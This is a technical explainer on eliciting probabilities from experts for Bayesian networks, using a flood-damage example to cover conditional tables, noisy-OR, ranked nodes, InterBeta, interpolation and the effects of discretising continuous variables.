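# Eliciting Continuous Conditional Probability Distributions from Experts for Causal Models

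## What a causal model needs from an expert

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows that form no loops, in which each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. Analysts use these networks to estimate risks and compare decisions in fields such as medicine, cyber security and flood protection. The network needs probabilities as well as a graph, and when there are few records, an expert such as a hydrologist, cardiologist or loss adjuster usually supplies them. Elicitation is the planned procedure that turns an expert's knowledge into probabilities.

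Modellers often rely on experts. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of environmental risk models. Of the 69 networks with a stated source for their numbers, 18 used expert judgement and no data, and another 41 used both. A separate review covered models of the benefits people get from ecosystems, and only 8 of its 44 networks used data alone.

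### One house, three variables

Suppose that flood damage to a house (D, in thousands of euros) depends on the depth of the water (W, in metres) and the warning time (T, in hours), which is how long the household has to carry things upstairs before the water arrives. The graph has arrows from W and T to D, so W and T are the parents of D, and D is their child.

No arrow joins W and T. That absence is itself a claim about floods, namely that knowing the depth tells you nothing about the warning time. Any three variables obey P(W,T,D) = P(W) P(T|W) P(D|W,T), by the ordinary rules of probability. The missing arrow lets the analyst replace P(T|W) with P(T):

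P(W,T,D) = P(W) P(T) P(D|W,T)

The left side is the joint distribution, which covers every combination of depth, warning time and damage. P(W) and P(T) are marginal distributions, which each describe one variable when nobody knows anything else about the case. P(D|W,T) is a conditional distribution, which describes the child for given values of its parents. A network of any size factors in the same way, with one term for each variable given its parents.

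For example, if deep water has probability 0.2, a short warning 0.3, and heavy damage 0.6 given both, then all three occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036. The expert doesn't have to estimate this joint probability or the marginal distribution of damage, which can be calculated by averaging P(D|W,T) over depths and warning times.

Working flood models have much the same components. *FLEMOflash* (Singh, Guntu and colleagues, 2026) uses networks built from surveys of German households and companies after flash floods in 2002, 2016 and 2021. Water depth was the best predictor of loss for every type of property, and for households, knowing what to do in an emergency also mattered.

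### Counting the questions

Each variable could have three states: shallow, medium or deep water; a short, medium or long warning; and light, moderate or heavy damage. The expert would then have to describe the damage separately for each of the 3 × 3 = 9 pairings of depth and warning time. Each pairing needs three probabilities, but they add up to one, so only two are free. That makes 9 × 2 = 18 free numbers for damage. Depth and warning time each need two more for their marginal distributions.

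A discrete child's conditional probability table lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. If the child and its k parents all have m states, the table holds mᵏ(m − 1) free numbers. Drury and colleagues give the general formula for when the numbers of states differ, which is the product of the parents' numbers of states multiplied by one less than the child's.

| States per variable | 2 parents | 3 parents | 4 parents | 5 parents |
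|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | 162 | 486 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

Adding parents enlarges the table most, because each one multiplies its size by m. In their network for household buildings, Singh and colleagues sorted depth into 7 classes, water contamination into 5, emergency knowledge into 6 and loss into 8. An expert would have to give the distribution of loss for 210 combinations of the three causes, which takes 1,470 free numbers. Even the survey has too little data to fill this table. Its 1,131 observations of building loss average about five per combination, and because real cases cluster, many rows would be empty.

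*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* (Hanea, Hilton and colleagues, 2022) warns that the burden of filling in such a table can lead to "informal and indefensible quantification". Analysts sometimes simplify the model instead. In a study of British pollinators described in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025), ten experts supplied 32 values. The analysts had planned finer states for the causes of bee abundance, but cut them to two so that the elicitation could finish in time. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports the same problem in research on how people picture causes, where eliciting every quantity in a causal network "quickly becomes unmanageable" as the number of variables grows. Some methods fill a table from a few answers,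 but they rely on assumptions about how the causes combine.

### When the variables are continuous

Real water depth varies continuously. If warning time and damage are continuous too, a table would need a row for 1.2 metres with three hours' warning, another for 1.21 metres, and so on without end. Each row would hold a distribution over damage instead of the two numbers in the discrete table. An expert can't answer infinitely many questions, so they describe the damage for a few combinations of depth and warning time, and an assumption fills in the rest.

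Even a single distribution has gaps, because experts usually give quantiles instead of drawing a curve. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the 5% quantile has 5% of the probability below it. In symbols, if F(d) is the probability that damage is at most d, the quantile for a share u is the smallest d at which F(d) reaches u. Hanea and colleagues report that experts usually give three quantiles, often the 5%, the 50% (the median) and the 95%.

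Suppose a loss adjuster judges that, with 2 metres of water and three hours' warning, damage is as likely to be above 60,000 euros as below, with a 5% chance of being under 20,000 and a 5% chance of being over 150,000. A normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, cannot match these answers, because the median is 40,000 above the lower value and 90,000 below the upper one. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of damage follows a bell curve, would need the ratio of the median to the lower value to equal the ratio of the upper value to the median. These ratios are 3 and 2.5, so the fit is closer but still not exact. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) point out in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that analysts often ask for three quantiles and then fit a distribution with only two adjustable numbers. They review families of curves that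 pass through the expert's answers exactly. Even then, the shape of the curve above 150,000 euros depends on the choice of family, because the adjuster has said only that this range holds 5% of the probability.

Then come the gaps between parent values. For a continuous child of a continuous parent, *A Variational Approximation for Bayesian Networks with Discrete and Continuous Latent Variables* (2013) gives as the simplest case a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the parent. For the house, that is

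D given W = w and T = t ~ Normal(a + bw + ct, σ²)

where b is the extra damage per metre of water, c the change in damage per hour of warning (presumably negative) and σ the spread around the mean. Four numbers now do the work of infinitely many distributions. But look at what the analyst has bought along with them. The third metre of water does as much damage as the first. An hour's warning saves the same amount at any depth, and the spread is the same in a puddle as in a flooded living room. In shallow water, with a mean of 5 and a σ of 10, the formula puts a 31% probability on negative damage.

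Discrete parents are easy to add to a continuous variable. In the mixed version that *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) describes, each combination of the discrete parents' values has its own line and its own spread, so houses with and without a cellar would need eight numbers in total. These models do not allow a discrete child to have a continuous parent, so "house condemned, yes or no" could not depend on depth in metres.

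Analysts have other ways to fill the gaps. They can divide the variables into intervals and use a table again. Korb and Nicholson, in *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, call this the simplest approach and note that many software tools require it. It does impose an assumption, because if 0.6 and 1.4 metres fall into one interval, the model has the same damage distribution for both. Analysts can also ask for quantiles at several parent values and fit a curve. Or they can elicit marginal distributions and the strength of the links between variables, and combine these into a joint distribution using functions called copulas. Continuous networks for flood loss are feasible where data exist. Paprotny and colleagues (2020), in *A probabilistic approach to estimating residential losses from different flood types*, built one for German, Italian and Dutch homes with five predictors, including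 depth and flow velocity.

### Differences between houses and gaps in knowledge

The adjuster gave a wide range, from 20 to 150, partly because houses differ, and two neighbours with the same water and the same warning can end up with very different bills. The adjuster also does not know what such houses lose on average. Engineers call variability in outcomes aleatory uncertainty, and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses a levee to separate them. The highest water level in the coming years is variable by nature, while the strength of the levee is fixed but unknown to the engineers, who could learn more about it through further study.

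A probability can describe variability or express a degree of belief about a fixed quantity. Straub and colleagues, like most others in the field, see no reason to reserve it for variability, though some authors would. The drawback of allowing both uses is that one distribution can represent either kind of uncertainty or a mixture.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose damage varies from house to house with a standard deviation of 30 around some average, and the adjuster's uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 20. For a single house, the combined standard deviation is √(30² + 20²), or about 36. For the mean damage over 1,000 such houses, it is about 20, because the differences between houses nearly cancel. An insurer who treated the 1,000 houses as independent draws from the single-house distribution would get 36/√1000, or roughly 1.1. The insurer would be far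 too confident, because any error in the adjuster's estimate of the average applies to every house.

The question must specify whether the expert is estimating damage to one house picked at random or average damage over all such houses. Perepolkin and colleagues distinguish elicitation about a model's parameters from elicitation about the next observation, and mention a hybrid that captures uncertainty and variability together. The hybrid requires some care because people have little intuition for variance. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) recommends asking experts about values they could observe and deriving the variance from their answers.

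Discrete tables raise the same issue, though less visibly. An entry of 0.6 might be a well-established frequency or a shaky guess. The difference doesn't affect a single prediction, but it determines how far the number should move when new data arrive. The pollinator experts gave a range as well as a best estimate for each value, which records how certain they were.

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, defines elicitation as expressing expert knowledge "in the form of probability distributions for uncertain quantities", and each quantity needs a definition. Hanea and colleagues require questions to have "clear operational meanings", so that someone with enough time and money could measure the answer. "Damage" alone does not meet this requirement, because it could mean the repair bill or the insurance payout, with or without furniture. Similarly, "depth" could be measured from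 the street or from the ground floor. Korb and Nicholson treat clarifying such terms as part of elicitation, since the numbers depend on how the expert interprets the words.

### Learning the depth and setting the depth

Even with careful definitions, the question "What would the damage be if the water were 2 metres deep?" remains ambiguous. It can mean that you learn the depth was 2 metres, say from a tidemark on the wall, or that somebody sets it to 2 metres, say by working a sluice gate. A barometer illustrates the difference. Its reading helps to predict the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

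If the flood graph is complete, the two readings of the question have the same answer. The answers differ when the graph omits a common cause of depth and damage. The type of flood could be one. According to Singh and colleagues, flash floods rise faster than river floods, with high flow velocities, more sediment and shorter lead times. If they also tend to be deeper at this site, a tidemark at 2 metres is evidence of a flash flood, and so of a fast current that did damage of its own. If a sluice had set the depth to 2 metres, that depth would not be evidence of the type of flood.

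Let one flood in five be a flash flood, and leave warning time aside. Water reaches 2 metres in half of the flash floods and in a tenth of the slow ones. At that depth the mean damage is 100 in a flash flood and 50 in a slow one. Of all floods, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% are flash floods that reach 2 metres and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% are slow floods that do, so a 2-metre flood is a flash flood with probability 0.56. This gives

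- if you learn that the depth was 2 metres: 0.56 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 ≈ 78
- if someone sets the depth to 2 metres: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is P(D|W=2) for learning that W is 2 and P(D|do(W=2)) for setting W to 2. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* explains that, in general, observing a variable gives information about the causes it shares with other variables, while setting it from outside makes it independent of those causes.

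Warning time (T) has the same problem, which matters for policy because a town that buys river sensors is setting T. If long warnings have mostly come with slow floods, past damage after long warnings will make the sensors look more effective than they are. Similarly, for uncontaminated water at least 2.3 metres deep, Singh and colleagues estimate a building loss of 22% of replacement cost, but only 5% where residents knew clearly what to do, a drop of 77%. An information campaign might well achieve less, because the estimate compares households as they were when surveyed, and better-off households more often reported clear knowledge. Singh and colleagues also note that the arrows in their model need not be causal.

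In an experiment reported in *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005), students distinguished between observing a value and setting it when the question spelled out which had happened. The 48 students studied records of 20 chimpanzees and a graph of three fictitious substances in the blood. Half of them saw a graph in which one substance raised the levels of the other two. These students estimated how many of 20 new animals would have a high level of the second effect. They answered 14.8 on average when a doctor had found the first effect to be high (the correct answer was 16), and 9.0 when a doctor had raised it by inoculation (the correct answer was 10). Students whose graph was a simple chain, where the distinction should not matter, gave nearly equal answers to both questions.

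That is encouraging, but when the doctor lowered the substance, the first group answered 6.3 where 10 was correct, so they still treated the lowered level partly as evidence about its cause. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that the students had trouble picturing a decrease from a normal level. This matters for floods because flood defences also lower quantities, and an expert in the field has no graph to look at unless the analyst provides one.

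It is hard to agree on a graph by questionnaire. *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024), a case study from COVID-19, reports limited success with structured methods for eliciting causal knowledge. The experts were uncomfortable with the methods' assumptions, and the team worked mainly through unstructured discussion. If discussion reveals that the type of flood is a missing cause, the analyst can keep the small graph and word each question for its purpose, asking about a depth read from a tidemark for loss estimates and a depth set by a sluice gate for flood defences. Alternatively, the analyst can add the type of flood as a third parent of damage. The two questions then have the same answer within each type, but the damage table doubles from 18 numbers to 36, and depth and warning time each need a separate distribution for each type.

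## Eliciting probability tables for discrete variables

After settling the graph and the wording of the questions, the analyst can fill in the tables for discrete variables in two broad ways. One is to ask the expert for every number and try to make each question quick to answer. The other is to ask for a few numbers and calculate the rest with a formula.

### Asking for every number

*Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a good example of the direct route, a network for cancer of the oesophagus intended to help doctors at the Netherlands Cancer Institute choose a therapy for each patient. Two specialists worked out the graph with the analysts in 11 interviews, but the probabilities were much harder to get. The institute treats only about 80 such patients a year, so its records contained too little data. Published studies often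 gave conditional probabilities in the wrong direction. For example, a paper might report that 70% of patients with this cancer smoke, when the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer.

That left the specialists' own judgement, and the standard ways of asking for it worked poorly. The analysts first asked them to mark several probabilities at once on a line labelled 0, 50 and 100. The specialists complained that the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks to look tidy. Mathematical notation confused them because they kept losing track of which side of the vertical bar held the condition. The analysts then asked them to imagine 100 patients with a particular kind of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquids. People usually find frequencies easier than probabilities, but this disease is so rare in the Netherlands that the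 specialists could not picture 100 such patients.

Gambles worked no better. In a gamble, the expert chooses between two lotteries with the same prize. One pays out if, say, a patient's tumour is longer than 10 cm, and the other has a known chance of winning. The analyst adjusts the known chance until the expert has no preference, then takes it as the expert's probability for the event. The specialists found many of these lotteries hard to imagine or unethical. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) gives the example of winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies. Gambles are also too slow for a network with thousands of table entries.

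So the team designed its own method. Each question was a short text about one patient, asking, for example, how likely a tumour of a given shape and length was to have grown a given distance into the wall. Beside the text was a vertical line marked with both words and numbers: (almost) certain at 100, probable near 85, expected near 75, fifty-fifty at 50, uncertain near 25, improbable near 15 and (almost) impossible at 0. The positions came from studies in which people listed the Dutch expressions they normally used, ranked them and judged how close in meaning each pair was. The specialists laid out all the sheets for one distribution on a table so they could compare their answers and check that they added up to 100.

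The words on the scale helped most when the specialists felt unsure, and in later interviews they used the numbers more. Having both words and numbers also prevented a misunderstanding. Oncologists rarely tell a patient that something is impossible, so these two used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, well below where the scale placed the word.

With this method, the analysts elicited 900 probabilities for the network's 39 variables in five interviews of about two hours each. Van der Gaag and colleagues report a rate of 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, but 900 in ten hours averages 90. The analysts also spent about 10 hours preparing for each interview and 2 to 5 hours processing the answers.

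Comparisons between distributions, rather than separate questions, supplied 27% of the network's numbers. The specialists began to describe one distribution by comparing it with another, for instance by saying that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" than patients with polypoid ones. The analysts took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth of invasion would move to the next depth. If the four depths had probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for polypoid tumours, they would have 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12 for ulcerating ones.

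The answers were usable but rough. Excluding zeros and ones, a fifth of the numbers that the specialists gave directly fell exactly on one of the scale's anchors, which suggests that the anchors influenced the answers. The team also estimated 368 of the probabilities from the records of 156 earlier patients. The specialists' figures fell within the 95% confidence intervals of these estimates in 68% of cases, but the intervals were 0.25 wide on average, so this was a lenient test. When the team entered each patient's symptoms and test results, the network's most likely cancer stage matched the recorded one for 51% of patients. After the team corrected errors in the records and added three variables for missing diagnostic tests, the share that matched rose to 85%. The higher figure is not an independent check, because the team found the faults by studying the same patients.

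Van der Gaag and colleagues intended these numbers as initial estimates. The next step would be to vary each one, see which changed the network's output, and use the slower methods for those.

### Letting a formula fill the table

Even at 150 answers an hour, some tables are too big. For example, the table for a child with three parents has 500 free numbers if all four variables have five states. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) counts the inputs an expert would have to supply for this table under different methods.

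| Method | What the expert supplies | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | Every row | 500 |
| Noisy-MAX | The effect of each parent on its own | 48 |
| Functional interpolation | A row for every combination of the parents' extreme states | 32 |
| InterBeta with parent weights | The best and worst rows, and a weight for each parent | 11 |
| Ranked nodes | A weight for each parent, and a spread | 4 |

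### Noisy-OR and independent causes

Noisy-OR is for a child that either happens or doesn't, with parents that are possible causes of it. Suppose that a flood can cut off a house's electricity in two ways. Water in the fuse box does so with probability 0.6, and a flooded substation with probability 0.5. If both happen, the power stays on only if both causes fail to cut it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The probability of losing power is therefore 0.8. In general,

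P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) ∏(1 − pᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability that cause i produces the effect by itself, and the product covers only the causes that are present. The leak is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect. With a leak of 0.1, the answer for the house becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. For ten causes, a full table requires 1,024 numbers, while this formula requires eleven, one for each cause and one for the leak.

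The wording of the question matters because of the leak. If the analyst asks how often the power fails when the fuse box is wet and the substation is dry, a consistent expert answers 0.64 (1 − 0.9 × 0.4), because some of those failures have other causes. Entering 0.64 as pᵢ would count the leak twice.

The formula assumes independence of causal influences, meaning that each cause works through its own mechanism, and whether that mechanism succeeds does not depend on the other causes. The causes themselves can still occur together, as a wet fuse box and a flooded substation usually do. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, consider the assumption too strong for most real systems because it does not allow for interactions.

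Noisy-OR can be badly wrong when causes interact. Suppose a blocked drain alone floods a cellar with probability 0.05, as does a broken pump alone, but the two together flood it with probability 0.9. Noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 for the pair. It also cannot represent a protective parent, since adding a cause never lowers the probability it gives.

Noisy-MAX extends the idea to children with several ordered states. Each cause produces some level of the effect, and the child takes the highest level. Practical results are mixed. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX fitted as many as half of the tables well in two out of three existing networks. They also mention a swine fever detection network in which a noisy-OR with a leak reduced the number of probabilities from 470 to 348. This reduction of about a quarter is far smaller than the formula gives for a single large table.

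### Ranked nodes

The ranked nodes method is for variables whose states have a natural order, such as light, moderate and heavy damage. The analyst gives each variable a scale from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal intervals, one per state. With three states, the midpoints are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Each parent's scale must run in the direction that raises the child's value, so if the child is flood damage, the top of the scale is deep water for water depth and a short warning for warning time.

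Take deep water (5/6) and a medium warning (1/2), and suppose the loss adjuster thinks that depth matters three times as much as warning time. The weighted mean is

0.75 × 5/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.75

The analyst centres a normal distribution on this value, cuts off the parts below 0 and above 1, and rescales the rest to add up to one. With a standard deviation of 0.15, light damage gets a probability of about 0.003, moderate damage 0.30 and heavy damage 0.70. The full method repeats the calculation for several points in each parent's interval and averages the results. The same two weights and one standard deviation produce all nine rows of the table, which would otherwise need 18 numbers.

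A weighted mean lets a good state of one parent make up for a bad state of another, which is sometimes wrong. An employee without the necessary skills may fail at a task however hard they concentrate. The method therefore offers three other ways to combine the parents' values. One pulls the result below the average, another pulls it above, and the third mixes the lowest and highest parent values. If no single rule fits, the analyst can split the table and use different weights in each part.

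Experts still cannot express some beliefs this way. Laitila and Virtanen point out that the two most probable states are always neighbours, so an expert who expects either light or heavy damage, but rarely moderate, cannot get that distribution. When all the variables have the same number of states and every parent is in its middle state, the child's most likely state must also be its middle one. An adjuster who thinks that medium water after a medium warning usually does heavy damage will find no weights that produce this result, and may spend a long time searching.

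People usually set the weights by trial and error, looking at the results. Laitila and Virtanen suggest asking the expert easier questions instead, such as which two states of the child are most likely when one parent is at its worst and the others are at their best, and the other way round. Software then finds which combination rules and ranges of weights agree with the answers. Their procedure is for scales with subjective labels such as "low" and "high", but analysts also use ranked nodes for continuous quantities divided into intervals.

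### Interpolating between extreme cases

InterBeta, developed by Mascaro and Woodberry, starts from rows of the table instead of a rule for combining parents. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) explain it in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* with a model of household food security in Victoria, Australia. The parents are physical access to food, food availability, and income.

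An expert first describes the best case, in which access and availability are good and income is high. The expert might estimate that 50% of such households have high food security, 20% marginal, 20% low and 10% very low. In the worst case, the figures might be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Software then fits a beta distribution to each set of percentages. A beta distribution runs from 0 to 1, and two numbers, α and β, determine whether it is flat, has a single peak, or peaks at both ends. With high food security at the low end of the scale, the best case gives roughly α = 0.6 and β = 1.2, and the worst case α = 1.6 and β = 0.9.

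Every other row gets a weight w between 0 (the worst case) and 1 (the best), and its two numbers lie proportionally between the extremes:

α = 0.6w + 1.6(1 − w) and β = 1.2w + 0.9(1 − w)

Consider a household with poor access, good availability and moderate income. These states score 0, 1 and 0.5, so w is 0.5 on average, which gives α = 1.1 and β = 1.05. That distribution is almost flat, so when the software divides it into four equal intervals, the four levels of food security get nearly the same probability.

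This simplest version treats the parents as equally important. The expert can instead weight them by naming the most important parent and rating the others relative to it (such as "80% as important"). Further versions add a weight for each state of each parent, or for each row of the table.

Interactions between parents are again the weak point. With weights on parents or their states, each parent's contribution to w does not depend on the states of the other parents. Row weights remove this restriction but require a number for every row. Even then, each row's distribution has to lie on the path between the best and worst cases, so the method cannot represent a combination of parent states that leads to a quite different distribution.

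Functional interpolation needs more rows from the expert but makes weaker assumptions. The expert describes the child for every combination of the parents' extreme states. For the house, these are shallow or deep water with a short or long warning. The analyst fits a normal distribution to each of these four rows, then interpolates the means and variances to get the rows with medium states. Suppose that on a damage scale from 0 to 1, the mean rises from 0.2 in shallow water to 0.9 in deep water after a short warning, but only from 0.1 to 0.5 after a long one. At medium depth, the interpolated means are 0.55 and 0.30. A long warning therefore reduces mean damage by 0.1 in shallow water, 0.25 at medium depth and 0.4 in deep water. The weighted mean in the ranked nodes method cannot represent this, because changing one parent always moves the mean by the same amount, whatever the state of the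 other.

The number of rows to elicit still doubles with each parent. If every parent has only two states, the method saves no work, because the extreme combinations make up the whole table. It also misses thresholds. If damage jumps once the water reaches the electrical sockets, a value halfway between those for shallow and deep water may be far off.

### How closely the shortcuts match full tables

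Researchers have tested these methods on tables that experts had filled in completely. They gave each method only the inputs it needs, used it to generate the remaining rows, and compared these rows with the experts' own.

Barons and colleagues did this for InterBeta with two tables. Five experts had completed the food security table, which has 12 rows of four probabilities. Ten pollinator experts had completed a two-state table for honey bees, which has eight rows. Both groups had followed the IDEA procedure, in which experts answer privately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each elicitation had taken two days in all.

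One of the four error measures is total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. For the experts' average food security table, using only the best and worst rows left a distance of 0.23. Parent weights cut this to 0.11, and weights for each state cut it only slightly further, to 0.09. Barons and colleagues conclude that the extra questions about states were not worth asking in this case.

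Parent weights helped so much because income affected food security far more than access or availability did, but the simplest version gives all three the same influence. That version produced the same distribution for three different rows, with 23% of households in the highest category, whereas the experts had said 22%, 26% and 75%.

The honey bee table is a less demanding test. Filling it in requires five numbers (two rows and three parent weights) instead of the eight in the complete table, so there is little room for savings or error.

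Errors in rows matter less if they cancel when the network averages over the parents. The distance for the overall distribution of food security was 0.11, about half the distance for the rows, with all parent states equally likely and using only the best and worst rows. This cancellation does not help a user who wants to know about one particular kind of household.

Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta with ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables from three networks: honey bees, food security and polar bear survival. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the experts' and the method's probabilities for a row. It is zero when the two agree and grows quickly when the method gives little probability to a state the experts thought likely. They also counted how often the method and the experts agreed on the most likely state.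 These are the results for the largest table, which concerns sea ice in the polar bear network.

| Method | Numbers needed | Mean divergence | Agreement on most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 70.8% |
| InterBeta, parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76.4% |
| InterBeta, row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 81.9% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 56.9% |
| Functional interpolation, beta version | 32 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

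Blomaard and colleagues recommend InterBeta with parent weights, which came close to the experts' table with 96% fewer numbers than full elicitation. Eliciting a middle row as well as the best and worst rows increased the divergence from 0.23 to 1.03, so more questions did not always help. An earlier comparison they summarise favoured functional interpolation for handling strong influences and uncertainty but found it more burdensome, so the ranking may depend on the kind of table.

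A bigger problem with both studies is that no expert supplied the weights. A computer searched for the values that best reproduced the finished table, and an analyst who needs a shortcut does not have that table. The results therefore show how well each method could do with ideal answers. The exception is the version that uses only the best and worst rows, which experts did provide. It was clearly less accurate than the version with parent weights. Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured protocol for eliciting the weights, and they propose a study with real experts next.

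The comparison may also be unfair in the other direction. It treats the experts' full table as correct, but people get tired and careless after answering dozens of similar questions. Eleven considered answers could in principle produce a better table than several hundred hurried ones. These tests can't show whether they do, because they measure distance from the experts' answers rather than from the true probabilities.

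The best and worst cases are sometimes hard to judge because nobody has seen them. Blomaard and colleagues therefore tried a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one good and one bad row they know something about, and the software extrapolates beyond them. Many pairs of rows did as well as the extremes if they were far enough apart.

Experts' corrections may be a weak safeguard against errors in a generated table, though analysts often plan to rely on them. Barons and colleagues describe a tool by Hassall's team that drafts a table from the parents' relative importance and lets experts edit it. Most users changed little, either because they had many tables to review or because they had no strong views of their own.

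### Simplifying the graph around one variable

Another way to shrink a variable's table is to change the arrows leading into the variable. The analyst can drop a parent that matters little, or replace two parents with a new intermediate variable that they feed into, which modellers call divorcing. Suppose flood damage has four parents with three states each: depth, flow speed, warning time and contamination. If damage also has three states, its table needs 162 numbers. If depth and speed first combine into "force of the water", also with three states, the damage table needs 54 numbers and the new variable's table needs 18, or 72 in total. This assumes that depth and speed affect damage only through that force.

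The 2025 paper on grouping causes applies the same idea to the independence assumption behind noisy-OR. Parents that interact share one mechanism, and only separate mechanisms need to act independently. The blocked drain and the broken pump would go into one group with a small table, while a burst pipe could stay separate.

In their review of structural methods, Drury and colleagues tested these options on one table from a cardiovascular disease model built from about 205,000 health records of Spanish workers. The child is anxiety (yes or no), its parents are depression, hypertension, sex and sleep duration, and the full table has 24 rows. The error below is the average difference per row between the true probability of anxiety and the simplified one.

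| Simplification | Numbers needed | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent | 12 | 0.027 |
| Combine two parents | 8 | 0.021 |
| Reduce all parents to one yes/no variable | 2 | 0.053 |
| Treat all causes as independent | 9 | 0.023 |
| Group interacting causes | 14 | 0.015 |

Grouping the parents, with hypertension on its own and the other three together, was the most accurate method, but it also saved the fewest numbers to elicit. Combining two parents was slightly more accurate than assuming full independence and needed one number fewer, although the order is reversed in the paper's discussion. The errors look tiny partly because anxiety is rare in many rows, where an error of 0.02 is serious if the true probability is 0.03, though it would be harmless at 0.5.

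As with the weights, a computer chose the simplifications using the true table. The version with one yes/no variable allowed more than eight million ways to divide the 24 rows into two groups, and an expert would have to find a good one through discussion. The intermediate mechanisms are also awkward to ask about, because often no one has observed anything that corresponds to them. Drury and colleagues suggest starting with plain logical rules, for example that either heavy rain or strong wind is enough to keep honey bees from foraging, and adding probabilities only where the experts find such a rule too crude.

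## Cutting continuous variables into intervals

All the methods so far produce a table, which needs a finite number of states. Water depth, warning time and damage are continuous, so someone must first cut their scales into intervals, a step called discretisation. Without it, the expert would face infinitely many questions. Langseth, Nielsen and colleagues (2009), in *Inference in hybrid Bayesian networks*, describe discretisation as probably the most common technique for networks that mix discrete and continuous variables.

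The analyst first chooses cut points for every variable, such as 1 and 2 metres for depth. Each interval becomes a state, and the expert fills in the table as before. The analyst then converts the answers back to the original scale by spreading each probability evenly over its interval. The resulting density looks like a staircase, where the height of each step is the interval's probability divided by its width.

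The loss adjuster's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for damage were 20, 60 and 150 thousand euros. Expressed as intervals, this is a probability of 0.05 for damage up to 20, 0.45 for 20 to 60, 0.45 for 60 to 150, and 0.05 for anything higher. The last interval needs an upper end. If the analyst puts it at 300, the mean damage is

0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.45 × 105 + 0.05 × 225 = 77

With an upper end of 500, the mean is 82, although the adjuster has said nothing new.

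Intervals and quantiles can therefore carry the same information about a single distribution. The analyst either fixes the values and asks for probabilities (intervals) or fixes the probabilities and asks for values (quantiles). The serious problems come from cutting the parent variables into intervals.

### Too many numbers or too little detail

For a child with three parents, going from five intervals per variable to ten raises the number of free probabilities in the child's table from 500 to 10³ × 9 = 9,000. Hanea, Kurowicka and Cooke (2006), in *Hybrid Method for Quantifying and Analyzing Bayesian Belief Nets*, blame discretisation for much of the burden on experts. Even with three intervals per variable, a child with seven parents has a table of 6,561 entries, of which 4,374 are free.

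Coarse intervals keep the table small but lose information. Suppose median damage is 10 + 30W, where W is the depth in metres. The median is then about 40 at 1.01 metres and 70 at 1.99 metres, but a table with cuts at 1 and 2 metres gives both depths the same distribution.

This matters a great deal when the model is used to compare flood defences. Suppose the expert centres each row on the formula's value at the middle of its interval, which is 55,000 euros for depths of 1 to 2 metres and 85,000 euros for 2 to 3 metres. A wall that lowers the water from 1.9 to 1.1 metres saves 24,000 euros according to the formula, but nothing according to the table. Sandbags that lower it from 2.05 to 1.95 metres save 3,000 euros according to the formula, but 30,000 euros according to the table.

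The correct row also depends on which depths are common within the interval. If most floods between 1 and 2 metres are barely above 1 metre, the row should be centred nearer 40 than 55. The expert has to average over the depths in the interval, usually without being told to. If a new levee later changes which depths are common, the row becomes wrong, even though each depth still does the same damage to houses.

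Coarse intervals can also break the independence assumptions in the graph. Suppose rainfall affects damage only through depth. Knowing the rainfall then doesn't help predict the damage if we know the exact depth, but it does help if we know only that the depth was between 1 and 2 metres, because heavy rain makes 1.9 metres more likely than 1.1. The discrete network still treats rainfall and damage as independent once the depth interval is known.

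Hanea and colleagues also object that rough intervals throw away much of the detail in existing records, such as decades of river gauge readings, which often give a good marginal distribution for a single variable. If there are also good records of overall damage, the expert's table should reproduce the distribution of damage in those records. This is hard because the table's overall distribution of damage only emerges after the software averages over all the rows.

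Using intervals reduces accuracy more for some questions than for others. Langseth and colleagues tested five intervals on a model of human reliability, in which two hidden traits affect whether a person performs four tasks correctly. Each trait follows a bell curve. The discretised model gave a probability of 0.177 that the person gets all four tasks right, close to the true value of 0.174. It was less accurate at estimating the traits of someone who gets all four right, especially in the tails.

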